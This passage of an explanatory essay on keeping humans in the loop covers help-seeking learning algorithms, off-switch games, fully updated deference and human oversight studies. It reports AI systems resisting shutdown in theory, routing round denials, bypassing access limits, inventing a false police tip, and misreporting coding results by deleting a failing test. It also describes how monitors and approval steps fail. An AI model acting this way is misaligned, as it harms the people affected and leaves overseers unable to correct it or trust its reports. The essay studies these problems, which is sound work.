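Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result, which still assumes local generalisation but adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, the class of policies that answer "yes" between two points and "no" elsewhere has a VC dimension of 2. When complexity is measured by VC dimension, the result also requires the situations to be fairly spread out. Under a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, an adversary can choose them.

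Their algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and then does the following on each step:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action that policy proposes.
3. It looks through its record of unfamiliar situations in which it asked for help, and finds the nearest one where the mentor took that same action. If even this is too far away, it asks again. If not, it takes the action.

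The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm each mistake can do. In the hospital, the robot would propose the corridor, find no similar case in which the porter used it with the light on, and call for help.

If n numbers describe a situation, then over T steps the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the bound on the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The table shows the bounds these powers give for a million steps, ignoring all other factors.

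| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 51 | 94% | 87% |

The last row matches the earlier example of a robot with 50 sensor readings and a lamp. With ten numbers, bringing the share of questions down to 10% would take 10^42 steps. These are upper limits, so the algorithm might do much better in practice. But the ignored factors include the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million steps, so the full bound may guarantee nothing over that time.

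The paper gives a bound with no hidden factors for its simplest case. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1, such as the time of day, describes each situation, and the porter's behaviour changes only twice, because a corridor closes for cleaning at noon and reopens at one. The algorithm divides the day into short intervals, asks once in each, and splits an interval in half when it has used it often. With L equal to 1 and one choice of settings, the algorithm asks at most about 158,000 questions in a million steps (16%) and adds at most 0.6% to the risk of catastrophe. A machine can therefore become independent gradually, at least when the rule depends on one quantity it can measure.

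### When mistakes are permanent and the work still has to get done

A robot that stays in a cupboard avoids catastrophe but does nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions can't be undone. It starts with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high reward for ever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward for ever. An agent can't learn which is which by trial and error, because it can't undo a wrong choice.

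Many earlier guarantees measure only how well an agent does from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck in Hell counts as a success. This paper compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same place and may have gone to Heaven.

The algorithm has the same structure as before, but the proof adds a step. The agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The safety guarantee therefore covers every definition that satisfies local generalisation, and the proof can use definitions that measure how far the agent's path departs from the mentor's. If the total departure shrinks to zero, the agent reaches nearly the same states as the mentor and earns nearly the same reward. The bounds on questions and on lost reward both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, again ignoring other factors, the agent could ask questions on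 3% of steps when n is 1 and 53% when n is 10.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which existing detectors do not provide, and an agent that observes everything relevant. The researchers suggest that an initial set of recordings could greatly reduce the number of questions, but the robot would still have to ask about untested constraints.

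*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gets a smaller bound by assuming more. It assumes that the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and how a human advisor behaves in it, and that one of them is true. It also assumes that the advisor never enters a *trap*, a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can earn, and that the advisor has at least a small probability of choosing the best action.

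The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in that situation. If so, it lets the advisor decide and learns from what the advisor does. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable. At the lit corridor, the robot would hand over control until it had watched enough detours to discard the hypothesis that the porter goes in.

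The bound on the number of decisions the agent hands over grows only as the fourth root of its planning horizon, which is about 32 for a million steps. But the bound also has factors that depend on the length of the list of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who picks the best action a tenth of the time, these factors multiply the 32 by more than 20,000, so the bound again guarantees nothing useful over this horizon.

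Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem about their pessimistic agent, both lines of work give a rate at which questions become rarer. But the total number of questions can grow without limit even as their share falls. In the hospital with the long tail, even a robot that asks exactly once about each new rule will always have more questions to ask, so the porter can spend less and less time answering but has to stay reachable.

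### Would the machine let itself be stopped?

In these theorems the agent asks for help because its algorithm requires it to. A machine that chooses whatever earns the most reward might instead work around its supervisor. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains why with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Similarly, a delivery robot can't make deliveries after someone switches it off.

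Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show that uncertainty can remove this motive. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. Its goal is the same as the human's, but it is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A human who never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise.

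Suppose the robot is at the lit corridor. It thinks that entering is probably fine and would earn it 5 points, but that entering might be wrong and lose it 20. A porter is watching remotely.

| Robot's confidence that entering is fine | Value of entering at once | Value of waiting, porter never errs | Value of waiting, porter errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.175 |
| 99.9% | 4.975 | 4.995 | 4.744 |

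At 90% confidence, the robot gains by waiting for the porter, even one who sometimes errs. At 99.9%, it gains almost nothing by waiting for a perfect porter and loses by waiting for a fallible one. With these numbers, it stops deferring to the fallible porter once its confidence passes 98.7%.

When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives a formula for the incentive to wait:

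Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

E[π′] measures how closely the human's decisions follow the true value of the action. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human's interruptions were random. More uncertainty and better human judgement both strengthen the incentive. As an example of the opposite case, the paper describes a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and works out when the robot defers for any belief and any pattern of human error.

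Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want is useless. The robot's incentive to defer is therefore strongest early and fades as it learns. That would be harmless if the robot became confident only about things it had learned correctly.

What each side can see matters too. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI helps a user delete files. The AI knows whether the deletion code suits the old or the new operating system, and only the user knows which system is installed. All four combinations are equally likely:

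| | Old-system code | New-system code |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the user does best by approving only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old-system code at once and waits only with new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. So an AI can do better by sometimes not asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and wants the same thing. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and need never defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. The isolation rule favours deference as long as the porter can see what the robot sees, because the porter also knows what the lamp means.

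### When the machine has nothing more to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their game is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into the *problem of fully updated deference*.

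Suppose a machine is unsure which of several goals people have. It could accept shutdown and leave things to people who know the answer. But it could also refuse, study people until it can learn nothing more, and then pursue its best estimate of their goal, and it would judge this option better. Once it has nothing left to learn, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. This is dangerous if its final estimate is wrong, which is when people would most want to stop it.

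Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Russell. Russell replies that a machine becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers initially gave every better goal a probability of zero. He says a machine with a broad prior would learn gradually, act cautiously and ask permission. He argues that even if the prior left out people's true goal but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value.

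Yudkowsky answers that the machine stops asking once it expects no further evidence to be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values, and that a machine built on it wouldn't let anyone correct the rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human goals that people can't correct.

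Russell's side can also reply that a fully updated machine will pursue what people want, provided it learns correctly and the true goal is among those it assigned some probability at the start. People would then have no good reason to stop it. The whole dispute is then about whether the machine's prior includes the true goal.

In the case of the isolation rule, if the robot's hypotheses include a rule about the light, the porter's command stays informative for as long as that rule is untested. If they include only the wrong rules about trolleys and closing times, the robot may be sure enough of one to treat the porter's "stop" as a mistake. Russell's 99.9% doesn't help here, because it refers to value obtained. A goal that agrees with the porter's on 99.9% of trips can still lose far more than 0.1% of the total value on the other trips.

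### A robot that is wrong about its own goal

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of a faulty design. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine treats the loss of 50 as a large gain. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, the risky action really is worth −50, and the machine takes it whatever the human says. These cases contribute −2.5 points to the average. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the overall average would be −0.6.

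A shutdown button that the machine may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty machine still expects a gain from carrying on. If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can order the safe action and press the button whenever the machine disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the places where the button works, it does so and the losses return. Carey tries two repairs:

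- If the designers reward shutdown generously, the machine shuts itself down even when nothing is wrong.
- If they compensate it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down, it leaves the button alone when avoiding it costs slightly more, but avoids it when doing so brings a slight gain.

Carey also considers a trial period, in which the machine follows orders for a while and gains independence only if its model predicted those orders well. This fails if the machine can't distinguish two of the human's actions. Suppose it records both as "a", although the human always does the better one. Its predictions are perfect throughout the trial, but afterwards it always does the worse one. A hospital that tapered its supervision after an uneventful trial could make the same mistake, because the isolation rule would not have affected the trial's results.

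The off-switch theorem still holds when the robot's beliefs about the human's goal are correct, but people want an off switch mainly for when those beliefs are wrong. Carey therefore proposes a small, separately verified module that can shut the machine down even if the rest of the design is wrong, and says that it seems feasible to describe such a system within the same framework. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind, so it takes a related approach and ranks separate safety rewards above the reward for the task.

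### How far can the porter step back?

The case for tapering depends on what each check achieves. Suppose that breaking a new rule is 10,000 times as bad as having to check a decision, and that a check always prevents it. A check is then worth making while the chance of meeting a new rule is above 1 in 10,000. That holds for the first 69,000 decisions with the 1,000 equally common rules, and for about the first 7.9 million with the long tail. If breaking a rule is instead 100,000 times as bad, the first figure rises only to 92,000, but the second rises a hundredfold to 785 million.

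In both hospitals, checking every decision eventually wastes effort that the porter could put into riskier ones. The case for tapering supervision is stronger when it takes time and the supervisors are fallible. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this choice over many steps, with an AI that learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is safe. Both sides have full information in this model, so it leaves out rules that only the human knows. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) partly fills this gap with a model in which only the human knows their own preferences and only the AI knows how reliable its proposals are.

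The best argument for supervising indefinitely is that the hospital will change. The theorems about asking for help assume that the mentor's policy stays fixed, but a hospital may open a new ward in the robot's fifth year and fit it with a new kind of warning light. The rule for that light is untested, however long the robot has worked there. A drop in the robot's questions doesn't prove that it is ready to work unsupervised either, because a robot that has confidently settled on a wrong rule also stops asking.

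These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the porter does several jobs. The porter can gradually stop approving every delivery as new rules become rarer. Answering the robot's questions takes less time each year, but there is no date when it ends. None of these results gives a reason to remove the porter's power to stop the robot, and Carey's examples give a reason to make that power independent of the robot's beliefs.

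Random checks are easy to add, but they catch a mistake only after the robot has made it repeatedly. If the robot breaks a rule once in every 10,000 decisions and the porter reviews 1% of decisions at random, the robot will break the rule about 100 times on average before a review catches it. That may be acceptable for a rule about noise at night, but for the isolation rule the hospital needs a robot that asks before it enters, or a door that locks when the light comes on.

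## How well does lasting human supervision work in practice?

The theorems about asking for help assume a mentor who is always available and right, but a real porter gets tired and has other work. To keep the robot out of the lit corridor, the porter has to see the move in time, recognise that the light matters, and have a working way to stop the robot. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, the porter prevents only about 86% of violations. In experiments with simple video games, people managed all three for about four hours. Evidence from people who supervise software agents at work is much less encouraging.

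### Four hours of watching Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human supervision under favourable conditions in *Trial without Error*. A program learned to play an Atari game, which was slowed down so that a person could watch every frame. If the program was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the program a penalty. After about four hours, a neural network trained to imitate the person's blocks took over from the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

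Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers picked an outcome in each game to treat that way.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None got through |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None got through |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 1 in 200 frames to 1 in 10,000 |

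Without supervision, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The supervisors, two of the researchers, had an easy job in some respects, because they had decided beforehand what counted as a catastrophe and had chosen only catastrophes that a single action could avert at the last moment.

Road Runner was harder because the program had an incentive to die. Dying at the right moment made it repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early version of the network blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the program found another way by running along the very top of the screen to the corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The network presumably failed to block this because the position looked different from the others, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised level. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting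 mistakes in the training labels, the retrained network cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero.

The trained network can apply a rule it has learned to a new robot. In Pong, it also blocked every catastrophe by other programs, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But like a robot that learns from demonstrations, the network learns only from what it has seen, which in its case is the supervisor's blocks. If the light stays off while the porter supervises, the porter never blocks a trip through the corridor, and the network learns that such trips are fine. After the porter hands over to the network, nobody who knows the rule is watching.

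*UniIntervene++* (2026) automates more of the supervisor's job for robots that learn in the real world. A second program learns when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a backstop, so someone who knows about the light may be watching.

Saunders and colleagues also found a reason to keep supervising a program after it has learned a rule. In a comparison run, they penalised catastrophes heavily but stopped blocking them, and the Pong program never stopped causing them. To find out why, they examined a program whose catastrophic moves were still being blocked. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of attempting such a move varied between one in a billion and 30%. A program that avoids the move for long enough probably forgets the penalty and has to try the move again to relearn it. The rate of attempts fell only when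 they switched learning off.

### The cost of enough examples

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for how long a person must watch before a network can take over:

watching time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the network needed 120 catastrophic examples, which comes to about four and a half hours of watching. It was this short only because the untrained program kept trying the forbidden move. A program that had already learned to avoid the move would try it about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. For another game, Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimate that supervision would take at least a year, because a program might need 100 million frames to reach every room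 with a ledge it could fall from.

In the hospital with a long tail of rules, the hundredth most common rule also applies in one decision out of 100,000. If the network needed 120 examples of it, the porter would have to watch without a break for the same 110 days at 0.8 seconds per decision, or for almost four years at a more realistic ten seconds.

The researchers suggest letting the supervisor rest while the machine is somewhere familiar. But the program that decides when to call the supervisor back must never miss a new kind of danger, and existing detectors of unfamiliar situations are not that reliable.

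### Seeing the action in time

Some harmful actions become obvious only when it is too late to stop them. In the talk slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans gives the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road. The supervisor can compensate by intervening well before the danger, as a driving instructor might. At the isolation rooms, the porter would stop the robot at the corner instead of at the door.

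Software agents act too fast for users to supervise them as they work, so many agents pause and ask for permission before running a command. This gives the user time to decide, but they can judge only what the request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

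*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask "Allow this action?" with no context. Others display the raw command, which a programmer can usually judge but most other people cannot. The delivery robot would have the same fault if it asked the porter to approve "laboratory to wards, shortest route" without showing the corridor and the lamp, because the porter would see nothing wrong with the request.

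### Recognising that the rule applies

Suppose every decision needs the porter's approval, and the light matters in one out of 10,000. The porter could approve everything without looking and be right 99.99% of the time. Spending ten seconds on each decision would mean about 28 hours of checking for every refusal needed, so anyone doing this job would be tempted to stop looking.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to decades of research on automation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Approval fatigue* sets in when people have approved so many requests that they stop paying close attention. People also tend to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A supervisor is therefore likely to choose the corridor more often when a robot asks "May I take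 the corridor?" than when it asks "Which way should I go?"

Supervising a machine gets harder as the machine improves. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which a more capable system leaves its operator with less practice and less awareness of what is going on. Practice can disappear quickly. Google's self-driving cars needed a human intervention every 1,244 miles in 2015 and every 5,128 miles in 2016, according to figures in Evans's slides. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper that draws on studies of many kinds of automation, so it doesn't give an error rate for someone supervising an agent.

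More direct evidence comes from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code would not catch it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so the 61% is a rough estimate.

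Developers in the same survey said they still step in when an agent misunderstands a task or changes more than they asked for. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. That can be a better use of attention, provided the trouble is visible and the harm is slow enough to interrupt.

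Years of supervision can also erode the knowledge that makes the porter worth asking. Today's porter knows what the lamp means from pushing trolleys past it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with an AI agent may never develop the skills needed to take over from it. In ten years the robot's supervisor may never have made a delivery or seen the lamp lit. Nobody in the control room would then know the rule, so having a human in the loop would no longer help the robot follow it.

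### When a careless approval becomes evidence

Developers often use people's feedback to train the next version of a system, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that poor oversight can then reinforce itself. For an untested constraint, a careless approval can be worse than no data.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that a rule forbids entering the lit corridor. It asks for permission to enter, and the porter, who is busy, approves. The robot's designers assumed that a porter who knows of such a rule would approve a violation by mistake only 5% of the time. By the same method as before, the likelihood ratio is 0.05, and the robot's confidence in the rule falls from 50% to about 5%. If the designers had known that the porter approves 90% of requests without reading them and refuses violations in the other 10%, the ratio would have been 0.9, and the robot's confidence would have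 fallen only to about 47%.

Designers need to know how attentive their supervisors are, and approvals alone don't show it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a system asks for permission less often because it treats repeated approval as growing trust, that inference could be wrong.

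### Stopping the machine

A porter who sees the problem and says no still has to ensure that the robot complies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. One reason, given in *Let the Agent Do It?*, is that agents try to find another path after a user denies a request. This is useful if the user objected only to one step, such as reading a private file that the task didn't need. But the user may have objected to the step's purpose. If the porter refuses the robot entry at the near end of the isolation corridor, the robot may drive round and go in at the far end.

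Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites. In some cases Claude bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others it used link shorteners to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude gets round an obstacle when it should stop. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

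A refusal is more useful if it includes the reason. "Not while the light is on" applies to both ends of the corridor, whereas "no" applies only to the door the robot asked about. Even a clear instruction may fail, as it did in some of the replays of the UK AI Security Institute's incident. A supervisor therefore also needs a control that works without the machine's cooperation.

### A false tip that took 72 days to find

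One case in Anthropic's report shows what can happen when no one checks an action beforehand. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form.

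According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms in general. Almost any adult would know not to invent evidence in a murder case, and the people who wrote the list surely knew it too, but they hadn't thought of a police form. It is less clear that training had never tested this constraint, since a language model will have read plenty about false police reports.

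Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, after 72 days, and most accounts say it told the police on October 7, nine days later. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and that it had been in the website's records, marked as spam. No investigator had acted on it, but that was luck rather than a result of Anthropic's supervision.

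Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also built a tool that blocked all the cases in the report in testing. That is a sensible minimum, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Like the network that learned from blocks in Pong, the tool might still let through a different kind of violation. Switching off internet access is the stronger protection because it doesn't require anyone to anticipate specific violations, such as those involving police forms.

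A wider search of the records may turn up more cases. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, access to transcripts from beyond the period of its cybersecurity incidents, as part of an independent investigation. But reviewers may have to work from misleading records. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it failed to convert. A reviewer who read only the final summary would have had no reason to suspect this.

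### Which rules does each kind of supervision catch?

Nobody can examine everything an active agent does, so organisations choose which actions a person sees and when. Each choice leaves different untested constraints without a human check.

| Form of supervision | Untested constraints it can catch | At the lit corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Any whose violation the request shows and the person recognises | The porter can stop the robot, if still paying attention |
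| Approval of irreversible actions only | Those involving an action that the designers listed as irreversible | The robot drives in, because driving isn't on the list |
| Checks on a random sample | Those the machine breaks often, after some harm | The porter will probably miss the first trip |
| Review afterwards | Those whose violation shows in the records | The porter learns of the trip too late, but can add the rule |
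| Physical or software limits | Any whose violation falls outside the limits | The robot cannot open the locked door |

Asking the supervisor only about irreversible actions saves their attention for serious decisions. This works well for deleting files and making large payments, which everyone knows are hard to undo. But someone has to list the irreversible actions, and the list can have the same gap as the training data. Driving down a corridor seems reversible because the robot can drive back. Only someone who knows what the lamp means would realize that the robot is carrying an infection to the ward, which can't be undone, and think to list the trip.

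Random checks and later reviews provide the log used for the Good–Turing estimate. They also let the porter prevent a second violation of the isolation rule.

Limits on what the machine can reach don't require anyone to notice anything at the time. In software, the usual form is a *sandbox*, a closed environment where the agent can act freely but can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a figure from Anthropic that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%. The remaining requests then get more attention. If a similar arrangement cut the porter's 10,000 requests to 1,600, checking them would take four and a half hours instead of 28. This helps only if the designers leave the lit corridor outside the sandbox, because otherwise the porter never gets the one request that matters.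 The sandbox also has to be set up correctly. In the incidents at Anthropic, a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet.

The same paper discusses systems that estimate the risk of each action and ask a person only when it seems high. This is the only approach it considers that promises both few requests and strong security, but it found no product that used it. It is also doubtful that the approach would work for untested constraints. A program that scores the risk of entering the corridor would need information linking the light to higher risk, and the robot could have used that information itself.

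### Can a law require people to pay attention?

The European Union's AI Act makes effective human oversight one of its main protections against AI risks. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's outputs, and intervene or override the system, while staying alert to their own automation bias. These abilities correspond closely to seeing the action, recognising the problem and stopping the machine. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do, with little consideration of whether a person can do it at every decision.

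Cost and speed are the most obvious objections to permanent human supervision. If the robot makes 200 decisions a day and waits one minute for each approval, it spends over three hours a day standing still, and the hospital pays a porter to answer. A software agent that takes a hundred steps in a few minutes loses most of its speed if a human must approve each one. Organisations then have a strong incentive to comply only on paper, by having someone click "approve" all day.

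A more serious objection is that supervision can give false reassurance. A hospital that believes the porter is checking every trip may decide not to pay for a lock on the corridor door. If the porter has stopped reading the requests, the patients are worse off than if the hospital had known it had no supervisor and fitted the lock. The supervisor may also get the blame for an accident that nobody in that job could reliably have prevented.

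Imperfect supervision can still help, because a supervisor who catches half of the violations prevents half of them, as long as the hospital doesn't drop other protections in return. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at important decisions and to design displays that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They want organisations to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue, and maintain their practical skills. In their survey, Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

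A hospital can also measure its own supervision. It could switch on the isolation light on random days when the rooms are empty, and count how often the porter stops the robot. If the porter stops it in 45 of 50 drills, the hospital can expect about one violation in ten to get through, and decide whether the door needs a lock. Drills also give the porter a reason to keep looking, and they add cases with the light on to the robot's records. But the hospital can only run drills for rules that someone has remembered.
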